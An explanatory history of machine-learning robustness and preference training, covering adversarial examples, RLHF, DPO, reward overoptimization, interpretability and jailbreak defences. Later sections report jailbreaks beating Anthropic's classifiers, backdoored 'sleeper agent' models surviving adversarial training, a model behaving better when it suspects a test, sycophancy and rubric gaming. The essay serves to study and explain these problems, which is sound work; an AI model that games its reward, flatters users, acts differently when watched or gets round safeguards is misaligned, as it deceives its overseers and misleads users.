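CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten categories. Mądry and colleagues let the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Their network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly and 45.8% under the strongest attack they tried. With ordinary training, the same design had reached 95.2% on unaltered photographs, so the protection reduced that accuracy by about eight points. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 98.8% for unaltered images and 89.3% under attack.

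Larger networks also withstood attacks better. Small networks trained against strong attacks sometimes gave every image the same label, although they could learn the task well without attacks.

By 2024 the best model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, had raised the CIFAR-10 figure from 45.8% to about 75% under the same limit on changes. That year, Brian Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that human accuracy would level off at about 90%, because some of the altered photographs no longer look like their original category. A perfect score is therefore not a sensible target.

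### Why researchers turned to proofs

Many other defences failed once someone attacked them properly. Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences from a leading machine learning conference in 2018. They found that seven worked mainly by making gradients useless to the attacker, and they defeated six of these completely and one partly. The 2013 tests on PDF files had given the same kind of false reassurance. Mądry and colleagues' method survived, but the results showed that withstanding one attack is weak evidence that a defence will withstand the next.

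Szegedy and colleagues had already suggested one way to get a guarantee. They calculated the most that each layer of a network could magnify a change in its input. If the product of these limits is small enough, no small change can alter the label. For a well-known image network, however, the limits for the eight main layers multiply to about 790,000, so the guarantee was far too weak to be useful.

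Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and three colleagues adapted SMT solvers to neural networks in 2017. Each ReLU in a network is either on, passing its input through, or off, giving zero. With each ReLU's state fixed, the network is a set of linear equations. A network with 300 ReLUs has 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, so their program, Reluplex, starts without fixing any and considers a ReLU's two cases separately only when it has to.

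The team tested Reluplex on 45 networks of this size, built for an aircraft collision-avoidance system that the Federal Aviation Administration was developing. The networks use measurements such as the distance and speed of another aircraft to advise the pilot or autopilot whether to turn. Reluplex proved that some networks would always give suitable advice in specified situations, and found inputs for which others would not. The proofs covered meaningful requirements because engineers could describe a dangerous approach precisely using distances and angles, which nobody can do for a cat using pixels.

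Exact proofs were too slow for large networks, so others used convex bounds, which replace each ReLU with a simpler shape that contains all its possible outputs. If a unit's input x lies between −1 and 3, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x and y ≤ ¾(x + 1)

At x = 0 the true output is 0, but these limits allow any value up to 0.75. Allowing these extra values makes the calculation much easier. Any guarantee it gives is still valid, but it may fail to certify a network that is safe. Eric Wong and Zico Kolter trained a network for handwritten digits this way, and proved that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could push its error rate on the test images above 5.8%.

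### Randomised smoothing

In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Kolter gave a guarantee that works for networks of any size. A smoothed classifier makes many copies of an image, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label them and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p_A the share of copies that get the most common label and p_B the share that get the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the image moves by less than

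R = (σ/2) [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixels.

Suppose that σ is 0.5, 90% of the noisy copies get the label "cat" and 10% get "dog". Then Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28, so

R = 0.25 × 2.56 = 0.64

The guarantee works because the noisy copies of two similar images overlap a great deal, so the votes for each label cannot change quickly as the image changes. In the worst case, moving the image a distance d reduces the share for "cat" to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5). At d = 0.64 this is Φ(0), or 50%, and "cat" is about to lose its majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter identified the worst case by directly reusing a lemma that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson had published in 1933 for statistical tests.

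On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method labelled 49% of test images correctly with a guarantee that no change within a distance of 0.5 would alter the label. Spread evenly over the roughly 150,000 colour values in a standard ImageNet input, that distance allows each value to change by only about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Each guarantee took about 100,000 runs of the network and has a small chance of being wrong, because the shares are estimated from a sample.

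### Who paid

| Work | Public money | Companies | Charities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | None named | None named | Sloan Fellowship |
| Lowd and Meek, 2005 | NSF fellowship | Microsoft Research, Meek's employer | None named |
| Biggio and colleagues, 2013 | Region of Sardinia; Germany's Humboldt Foundation | None named | None named |
| Szegedy and colleagues, 2013 | None named | Google and Facebook, as employers | None named |
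| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | NSF | Google fellowships | Sloan Fellowship |

The table understates public support, because Dalvi's team and Lowd worked at the University of Washington, a public university, and the Humboldt Foundation gets most of its money from the German government. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* thanks two colleagues in its acknowledgements and names no funder.

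None of the charitable money in the table came from funders concerned with AI safety. The Sloan Foundation supports promising young scientists in many fields. A 2018 paper on convex bounds by Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang acknowledged safety philanthropy from the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker concerned partly with risks from AI. By then companies had helped make the problem famous, and public grants had supported research on it for more than a decade.

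### The view from 2005

A funder in 2005 had strong practical reasons to support work on adversarial classification. Spam was a costly nuisance, and Dalvi and colleagues listed fraud, computer intrusion and counter-terrorism among the other areas where people try to deceive classifiers. The theory was also promising, since Lowd and Meek had proved that a sender could get spam past a common type of filter without knowing how it worked.

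Dalvi and colleagues proposed extending their work to several other classifiers, though not to neural networks, so a careful reviewer might have guessed that other classifiers had the same weakness. Nothing in the two papers suggested that a classifier could be made to change an image's label by alterations people can't see, or that developers would later adapt adversarial training to language models.

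Adversarial training of neural networks probably didn't depend on the spam research either. Szegedy and colleagues found the problem without citing the spam research. The first version of Mądry and colleagues' paper, posted in 2017, cites Wald and uses Danskin's theorem, but does not cite Dalvi, Lowd or Biggio. On this evidence, the older military and statistical theory is a documented source of adversarial training, but the spam work, though similar, is not. Image researchers could have learned of the problem several years earlier from the spam papers, but they seem not to have read them.

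## 2017–2026: Training language models on human preferences

The method that taught a simulated robot to do backflips also works on text. A language model replaces the robot's policy, and people compare two answers to the same request instead of two video clips. Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019. That year Florian Böhm and colleagues, in work led from a public university in Germany, used people's ratings of summaries to train a model to summarise news. By 2022 OpenAI had developed the approach into a general procedure for making language models follow instructions.

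### From two answers to a reward

RLHF for a language model usually has four steps:

1. People write good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains a pretrained model to imitate them. The result is the starting model.
2. The starting model writes two or more answers to each of many new requests, and people choose the better one.
3. A copy of the starting model, with a new last layer that outputs a single number, learns to predict these choices. This copy becomes the reward model.
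4. A reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to write answers that score higher, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model.

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this procedure to train models that summarise posts from the website Reddit. For each pair of summaries, the reward model's loss is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

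where r_w is the score of the summary that the person preferred, r_l is the score of the other one, and σ is the logistic function, so σ(r_w − r_l) is the Bradley–Terry probability of the person's choice.

Suppose the preferred summary scores 0.8 and the other scores 0. The reward model then gives the preferred summary a 69% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.37. At first, the loss falls by 0.31 per point as the higher score rises or the lower one falls. Moving each score by 0.31 in the right direction raises the probability to 81% and cuts the loss to 0.22. If the person had preferred the other summary, the loss would have been 1.17 and the correction to each score 0.69, so surprising choices change the scores more. In practice, gradient descent changes the network's parameters, not the scores directly, so the scores of similar summaries change too. This is how the reward model learns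 to judge text that nobody has compared.

### The penalty for drift

In the fourth step, the language model's reward for giving answer y to request x is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π is the model in training, π₀ is the starting model and β sets the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1 and the model in training is 20 times as likely as the starting model to give an answer, the penalty for that answer is 0.1 × log 20 ≈ 0.3. The average of this logarithm over the model's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

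Stiennon and colleagues took the penalty from earlier work on dialogue by Natasha Jaques and others. It discourages the model from giving the same kind of answer every time and keeps its answers similar to those the reward model was trained on, where the scores are most reliable.

### How PPO limits each update

Both OpenAI projects used proximal policy optimization (PPO) in the fourth step. PPO is a policy gradient method, and for a language model each token is an action. The gradient gives the direction in which to change the policy, but not how large the change should be. A large change can be harmful because the gradient comes from the old policy's experience, which provides little information about a very different policy.

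Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, extended a result of Sham Kakade and John Langford to deal with this problem. Let A be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the policy's average in that state. Let L(π′) be an estimate of the new policy's total reward that uses the states the old policy visited. They proved that the true total, J, satisfies

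J(π′) ≥ L(π′) − C × KL(π, π′)

where C = 4γ max|A| / (1 − γ)² and the KL divergence is the largest in any state. The two sides are equal when the policy doesn't change, so any update that raises the right-hand side must also raise the true reward.

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, the penalty coefficient C is about 40,000 times the largest advantage, which would allow only tiny steps. The team therefore replaced the penalty with a fixed limit on the average KL divergence, called a trust region, and gave up the strict guarantee. Kakade's natural gradient is an approximate version of the same update. The test problems included the pole on a cart from Barto, Sutton and Anderson's 1983 paper. The Office of Naval Research, DARPA and the Army Research Office paid for part of the team's work at Berkeley. Researchers still use the bound, for example in *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for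 LLM Agents with Stable Optimization* (2026).

John Schulman then worked on a simpler algorithm at OpenAI. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, replaced the trust region with clipping. If ρ is the new probability of an action divided by its old probability, PPO maximises the average of

min [ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A]

where clip moves ρ to the nearer limit if it falls outside them. Take ε = 0.2 and a token with a probability of 10% and an advantage of 2. Raising the probability to 12% raises the expression from 2 to 2.4. Raising it to 15% still gives 2.4, so the algorithm gains nothing by going further. If the advantage is −2 and the probability has risen to 15% by mistake, the expression is −3 and not −2.4. The minimum keeps the full cost of the mistake, so the algorithm has a reason to correct it.

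Clipping averaged 0.82 on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that random behaviour gets 0 and the best result gets 1. The best version with a KL penalty averaged 0.74, and the version with neither averaged −0.39.

PPO estimates advantages using a critic trained to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. It adds up the critic's temporal-difference errors, giving less weight to later ones, so RLHF with PPO directly reuses Sutton's method as well as the policy gradient. The Bellman equation is simpler here than in control problems because the developers set the discount factor γ to 1 and the reward model scores only the finished answer.

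### Summaries that people preferred

Stiennon and colleagues started with 123,169 Reddit posts, each with a summary by the person who posted it, and collected 64,832 comparisons. Ziegler's team had found that its labellers, the people who made the comparisons, often judged quality differently from the researchers. Stiennon's team gave its labellers detailed instructions, answered their questions in a chat room and checked their work. Labellers then agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other (73%).

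People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback to the original posters' summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large that was trained only to imitate the posters, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. After a correction for length, people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model about 65% of the time. That model also summarised news articles nearly as well as a model of the same size trained on news summaries.

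The project required far more computing and labour than the 2017 Atari experiments. Reinforcement learning for the larger summarisation model took about 320 GPU-days, and collecting the human comparisons took thousands of hours.

### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) applied the same steps to requests of all kinds. They hired about 40 contractors, whom they chose using a screening test. The training data included about 13,000 requests with written answers, 33,000 with ranked answers and 31,000 for reinforcement learning. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers. To save time, contractors ranked four to nine answers at once, which gave 6 to 36 pairs per request.

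The resulting models, called InstructGPT, at first did worse than the original GPT-3 on some standard language tests. The team mostly fixed this by adding a term to the objective:

average of [r(x, y) − β log (π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ × average of log π(text)

The last average is over pretraining text, and γ, which is not a discount factor here, sets its weight. The model therefore continues to train on predicting ordinary text while it learns to produce responses the labellers prefer.

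Labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to GPT-3, which is the same size, 85% of the time. They also preferred an InstructGPT model with only 1.3 billion parameters to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should use only the information supplied, InstructGPT gave invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3, but it did not improve significantly on tests of social bias.

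These results combine safety with usefulness. Labellers prioritised helpfulness during training, even for potentially harmful requests, but prioritised truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation.

### What OpenAI inherited and what it added

| Part of the method | Source | Payer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula for preferences | Bradley–Terry model, 1952 | Probably the US Department of Agriculture |
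| Critic | Temporal-difference learning, 1984 | US Air Force |
| Limit on each update | Trust region policy optimization, 2015 | US Navy, DARPA and US Army, in part |
| Clipping | PPO, 2017 | OpenAI |
| Pretrained model | GPT-3, 2020 | OpenAI |
| Customers' requests and labellers' judgments | InstructGPT, 2022 | OpenAI |

OpenAI did much more than apply known mathematics. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. Labellers preferred InstructGPT to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The public collections were mostly tasks that a computer can easily mark, such as classification, whereas about 57% of customers' requests were for open-ended writing or brainstorming. OpenAI knew this from its customers' requests, an advantage a university group would not have had.

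Much of the engineering was also new. When the team mixed all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because each answer appeared in several pairs. Processing all the pairs from one request together prevented the overfitting and required less computation.

The loss function also draws on research on ranking search results, a source that histories of RLHF often leave out. Stiennon and colleagues write that their approach to reward modelling came from this research, and they cite work by Thorsten Joachims on learning from clicks.

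### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that a developer can skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, begins with a known solution to the problem of maximising reward minus the KL penalty:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by a factor that grows with the reward. Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible answer. But solving the equation for the reward gives

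r(x, y) = β log [π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels. The loss for one pair becomes

loss = −log σ(β log [π(y_w | x) / π₀(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π₀(y_l | x)])

where y_w is the preferred answer and y_l the other. Every quantity in this formula is a probability that the language model or its starting version can calculate, so ordinary gradient descent is enough.

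Before training, the two models are identical and the loss is log 2, or 0.693. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the preferred answer's probability and halves the other's, the difference in the brackets becomes 0.1 × (log 2 + log 2) = 0.139, and the loss falls to 0.626.

In a test on summarizing Reddit posts, GPT-4 rated DPO's summaries better than the human-written ones about 61% of the time, and PPO's 57%. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. The models had at most 6 billion parameters, so the results did not show that DPO would do as well with the largest models.

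DPO relies more on the Bradley–Terry model than PPO does, because the cancellation works only if preferences depend on a difference between scores. Universities also kept contributing after companies had taken the lead. Rafailov's team, for example, worked mainly at Stanford, with money from the university and the Office of Naval Research.

### Judgments from models and checks by computer

Human judgments are expensive, so developers began using language models to judge answers. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described Constitutional AI, in which people write a list of principles, a language model decides which of two answers follows them better, and a reward model learns from those decisions. People no longer have to compare pairs of answers for harmfulness.

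Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is used for tasks where a program can check the answer. The reward might be 1 if a mathematical answer matches the known solution or if code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. According to *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek showed with its R1 model in 2025 that the method improves reasoning.

DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has no critic. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and the advantage of each attempt is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The group's average works like the baseline that Williams subtracted in 1992. Without a critic, GRPO does not use temporal-difference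 learning, so training with it does not draw on that part of the Air Force's contribution.

Most requests have no answer that a program can check. For these, developers often use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that a language model marks as met or not. The reward is the total weight of the criteria met divided by the total weight of all the criteria. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, an answer that meets the first and last criteria earns 4/6, or 0.67.

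### What developers use in 2026

DeepSeek describes its training in more detail than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so its reports are better evidence of current practice than theirs, though the other companies may train their models differently. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trains a specialist model for each subject, using examples and then GRPO with requests and rewards chosen for that subject. A single model then learns from the specialists by on-policy distillation, in which it writes its own answers and adjusts its token probabilities towards the specialists'. Distillation replaced a final stage of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks.

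*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports no new training algorithm. DeepSeek credits essentially all of the model's improvement to larger and more varied sets of artificial tasks with checkable results. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), from the American chip maker Nvidia, also uses reinforcement learning, in this case to train a model to write mathematical proofs. The training used 9,597 problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in a batch.

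The training objective has changed less than the source of the reward. *Reinforcement Learning for Hierarchical Reasoning Rewards* (2026) describes training with PPO or GRPO as maximising a reward minus a KL penalty, whether the reward comes from a person or a program. The Bradley–Terry model, however, is not used when a program marks each answer right or wrong.

Comparisons remain useful where no such program exists. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that absolute scores from a rubric distinguish poorly between answers. They had a model compare answers in pairs instead, and changed the criteria as training went on. In creative writing, people preferred the trained model to the original 70.5% of the time. For a similar reason, Bradley had recommended in 1953 that food researchers use comparisons rather than scores.

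### When a model exploits its reward

Any learned reward imperfectly captures what people want, and training against it too hard makes answers worse. Stiennon and colleagues saw this when they weakened the KL penalty. People liked the summaries better at first, but eventually the reward model gave its highest scores to summaries that people disliked.

Measuring the effect with people would take a huge number of judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in their place. This "gold" model labelled pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from the labels. The researchers then optimised answers against a small model and checked them with the gold one. One way to optimise is best-of-n sampling, in which a model writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. For this method, the gold score followed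 the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. If α were 1 and β 0.25, the gold score would peak at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. Picking the best of 22,000 would give d = 3 and a result about as good as picking the best of six.

This decline implies that the reward model makes worse mistakes on the unusual answers that optimisation finds. If its score were the true quality plus independent random noise of equal variance, half of every apparent gain would be real and quality would keep rising. Larger reward models and more data reduced the problem. A stronger KL penalty only made training stop earlier on the same curve, although the researchers warned that this result might depend on their settings.

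DPO is still prone to overoptimization, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same kind of curve fits DPO and similar methods. Correcting for answer length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse.

One example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2023 that people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched their views, and that people and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users too much. The company said a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed.

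Rubrics have the same weakness. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives the example of a model that opens every answer with a bulleted summary, whatever the content, to satisfy the criterion "well-organized". The proposed fix is to leave out some criteria at random at each step, so that the model can't rely on any one of them.

Another approach is to limit how far a model may drift. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how the limit should depend on the number of comparisons, M. They found that the improvement grows roughly with

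√min(log M, K)

where K is the permitted KL divergence. Beyond about log M, further drift brings no benefit and risks making answers worse. The formula also implies that more data helps only slowly. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100 million doubles log M, but raises the greatest possible improvement by only about 41%. The formula fitted their experiments closely, although a large reward model again took the place of people.

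### One score for everyone

InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. Some disagreements came from mistakes and others from differences of taste. A reward model gives each answer one score, so it treats both as noise.

Suppose that 60% of people prefer short answers and 40% prefer long ones. The Bradley–Terry model then scores short answers log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41 points higher. If the starting model writes both kinds equally often and β is 0.1, the formula behind DPO implies that the best model will write short answers about 98% of the time (odds of 1.5¹⁰ to 1), nearly eliminating the answers that 40% of people prefer. With β = 1, it would write short answers 60% of the time, but it would also learn less from judgments on which everyone agrees.

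Lambert and colleagues argue that RLHF inherited such assumptions along with its mathematics. Control engineers can usually define success, for example as using the least energy, and the reward for an action stays the same. But human preferences change over time and with context, and may shift while a labeller works through many comparisons. Economists also disagree about whether one can add up different people's preferences at all. Lambert adds in a later book chapter, *The Nature of Preferences*, that the word "value" obscures the problem, because it means expected reward in reinforcement learning and a moral principle in discussions of alignment.

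The argument is right about current practice, but the problem does not come entirely from the older mathematics. Bradley and Terry tested whether judges had the same tastes and found that two judges of roast pork did not. An RLHF developer could run a similar test on any dataset that records who made each judgment.

Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the held-out group's choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the groups they were trained on. This shows that the preferences were not peculiar to a few labellers. But all the labellers had passed the same screening test, and the researchers said that their method aligned GPT-3 with "the stated preferences of a specific group of people".

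More recent work tries to preserve differences in people's preferences. Lambert cites proposals to combine judgments using voting theory, a dataset called PRISM that records individual preferences across cultures, and reward models that adapt to each user. These adaptive models solve the averaging problem but could make sycophancy worse, since a model adapted to a user's opinions can flatter that user more precisely. Voting rules avoid this, but Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no method of combining people's rankings can meet every reasonable standard of fairness at once.

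## 2018–2026: Causal tests, adversarial training and proof applied to current models

Preference training doesn't explain how a language model produces its answers, and it gives little assurance about what the model will do when someone tries to misuse it. Researchers have drawn on older work on causality, adversaries and proof to address both problems.

### Copying one value between two runs

Activation patching tests what a part of a neural network does. A researcher runs the network on two inputs, copies an internal value from one run into the other, and measures how much the output changes.

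Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) took this kind of test from mediation analysis in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their version, the treatment is a change of wording, and the mediator is a component of the network, such as a neuron (a single unit). They studied gender bias in OpenAI's GPT-2 by comparing the probabilities of "he" and "she" as the next word.

| Text | "he" | "she" | Ratio |
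|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse said that | 3.1% | 22.4% | 0.14 |
| The man said that | 31.5% | 2.4% | 13.1 |

The total effect of changing "nurse" to "man" is 13.1 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 92.6. Suppose a researcher runs the "nurse" sentence again but gives one neuron the value it had in the "man" sentence, and the ratio rises from 0.14 to 0.21. The indirect effect through that neuron is 0.21 ÷ 0.14 − 1 = 0.5, a tiny part of the total. To find the direct effect, the researcher would change the word but hold the neuron at its "nurse" value.

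Vig and colleagues found that a small part of the network accounted for much of the bias, and that some components amplified each other's effects. Larger models were more biased. The direct and indirect effects added up to roughly the total effect, which surprised them because the network is far from linear.

When components work together, copying one value at a time between runs can be misleading because the result can depend on the direction of copying. Suppose the output is 10 × max(0, a + b − 1), and the neurons a and b are both 0 for the first input and both 1 for the second, so the outputs are 0 and 10. Copying either a = 1 or b = 1 alone into the first run leaves the output at 0, so neither neuron seems to matter. But copying a = 0 into the second run cuts the output from 10 to 0.

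### From locating facts to testing explanations

In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and two colleagues used a variant, causal tracing, to look for where a language model stores facts. They gave the model a phrase such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" and added noise to the subject's name until the model no longer answered "Seattle". They then restored internal values from the run without noise, a few at a time. Restoring values in the middle layers, at the end of the subject's name, often brought the answer back. The team then edited weights in those layers, which changed the model's answers.

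In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found almost no relation between the strength of a layer's causal tracing result and how well edits to that layer worked. Causal tracing shows where restoring information is enough to recover an answer, but not necessarily where the model stores the fact.

Causal abstraction tests a whole explanation instead of a single component. Atticus Geiger and colleagues at Stanford introduced it for neural networks in 2021. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a researcher believes that it adds the first two before adding the third. The researcher runs it on 1, 2 and 3, where the first two numbers sum to 3, and then on 4, 5 and 6, where they sum to 9. If the researcher is right, replacing the activity thought to hold this sum in the first run with the activity from the second should change the first run's answer from 6 to 9 + 3 = 12. The explanation's score is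 the share of such swaps for which the network gives the predicted answer.

The network may not store the intermediate sum in any single neuron. Researchers therefore apply a mathematical map to the network's activity, swap part of the result between the two runs and convert it back. They usually use linear maps, which can only form weighted sums of neuron activations.

### When any explanation fits

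In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved under fairly weak assumptions that, without that restriction, some map will match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different internal activity, so a complicated enough map can recover the input from the activity and do the algorithm's computation itself.

Sutter and colleagues confirmed this on language models with random, untrained weights. The task was to complete sentences like "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". Untrained models can't do this, yet the maps reached a perfect score for an algorithm that can. As training went on, simpler maps were enough for a perfect score, so the complexity of the map seems to contain real information about the network. But they found no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

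One response is to use only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model representing a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. This gives the linear restriction some support, but researchers who search mostly with linear maps will mostly find linear representations. Researchers can check a result by fitting the same kind of map to an untrained copy of the network. If the copy scores as well as the trained network, the score is not evidence of what the network learned.

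Simpler interventions avoid much of this difficulty, and developers already use them on current models. In September 2025 Anthropic suppressed internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the company associated with recognising a test. The model then misbehaved more in some cases, which suggested that its good behaviour partly depended on suspecting a test. Anthropic could learn this by changing the activity and observing the effect on behaviour, without a full account of the model's reasoning.

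### Diagrams of an agent's incentives

Researchers can also apply causal diagrams before they build a system. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Tom Everitt, Ryan Carey and colleagues adapted the influence diagrams that decision analysts had developed in the 1970s to ask when an AI agent would get more reward by influencing a variable, such as a user's opinions. In a diagram with one decision, this is possible only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that variable to the reward.

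Their example is a system that recommends posts. Suppose balanced posts get 5 clicks a day from each user, while extreme posts get only 4 on the first day but change users' tastes and get 9 on the second.

| Reward | Balanced posts over two days | Extreme posts over two days |
|---|---|---|
| Actual clicks | 10 | 13 |
| Clicks predicted from users' original tastes | 10 | 8 |

A system rewarded for actual clicks does best by changing people's tastes. If its designers reward predicted clicks instead, changed tastes no longer affect the reward, and the system does best by showing balanced posts.

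The diagram has to include everything the system can affect, which is easier for a recommender than for a general chatbot. It also shows only what an ideal agent would gain, but a trained model may have learned to pursue something else. These diagrams have so far been more useful for reasoning about designs than for checking finished models.

### Training a chatbot to resist attacks

Developers train chatbots to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with biological weapons. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help anyway. The obvious remedy is adversarial training, which here means finding jailbreaks and training the model to refuse them. Developers also have to keep training the model on harmless requests, or it may learn to refuse everything.

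Mądry and colleagues' formulation for images, which minimises the worst-case loss, applies in principle to text too, but the worst case is harder to find. Words don't change by small amounts, so an attacker can't simply follow a gradient. Researchers therefore attack the numbers inside the model. In 2024 Sophie Xhonneux and colleagues altered the numerical form in which the model receives each token. Abhay Sheshadri, Stephen Casper and colleagues altered activity in later layers. Their models resisted jailbreaks better than models trained with a method that searched over actual text, and training took orders of magnitude less computing. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who had worked on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, co-authored that paper.

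These internal changes are substitutes for real attacks, and some real attacks may resemble none of them. Adversarial training can also hide a problem. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic gave models a hidden fault, set off by a particular trigger in the prompt. Adversarial training stopped the bad behaviour on the researchers' test prompts, but the models became better at recognising the real trigger and still misbehaved when it appeared.

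### Classifiers around the model

Companies also put separate classifiers around a chatbot to check requests and answers. In early 2025 Anthropic described classifiers trained on artificial examples of permitted and forbidden text, some of it disguised with known jailbreak techniques. In an automated test with 10,000 attacks, the classifiers reduced the success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also raised the refusal rate for ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and increased computation by about 24%. A version from January 2026 needed far less computation.

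The 4.4% figure is an average, and the worst case can be higher. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance, someone who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a company can close the account of someone who keeps trying. But in a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got past all eight levels of Anthropic's test, and one did so with a universal jailbreak, a single approach that works on many requests.

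Other defences did much worse. In October 2025 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences with attacks they adapted to each one. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero. Carlini had helped to break defences for image classifiers in the same way in 2018.

The UK government's AI Security Institute reported in December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, though finding them was getting harder. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later. In February 2026, researchers at the institute described an automated attack that beat Anthropic's classifiers by observing only whether they blocked each attempt. Because the attack needed a great many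 attempts, the researchers recommended watching for suspicious patterns across them. Lowd and Meek had pointed to much the same weakness and remedy in their 2005 research on spam.

Trained safeguards therefore make misuse slower and more difficult. This is useful when most people who try will give up, but it doesn't make misuse impossible.

### Why guarantees for images have not carried over

Guarantees for image classifiers cover every change within a certain distance, which is sensible because a tiny change to a photograph of a cat leaves it a photograph of a cat. Text has no comparable distance, since adding "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning and changing every word can preserve it. An attacker can also disguise a harmful request by inventing a story, switching languages or spreading the request over several messages. Nobody has defined a set that contains all such disguises and excludes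 innocent requests.

Some narrow guarantees do exist. In 2023 Aounon Kumar and colleagues designed a filter against attacks that add text to the end of a harmful request. The filter deletes the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit such as 20. A classifier checks the full message and every shortened version, and the system refuses if the classifier flags any of them as harmful. If an attacker has added up to 20 tokens, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the filter catches the attack whenever the classifier would have caught the original.

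The number of checks rises quickly when the added text can be anywhere. For a message of 100 tokens, checking for up to three inserted tokens requires more than 166,000 checks. If the attacker rewords the request, deleting tokens won't recover the original, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argued that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful AI system. OpenAI tested ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A developer could even plant a hidden fault that is practically impossible to find without knowing the trigger.

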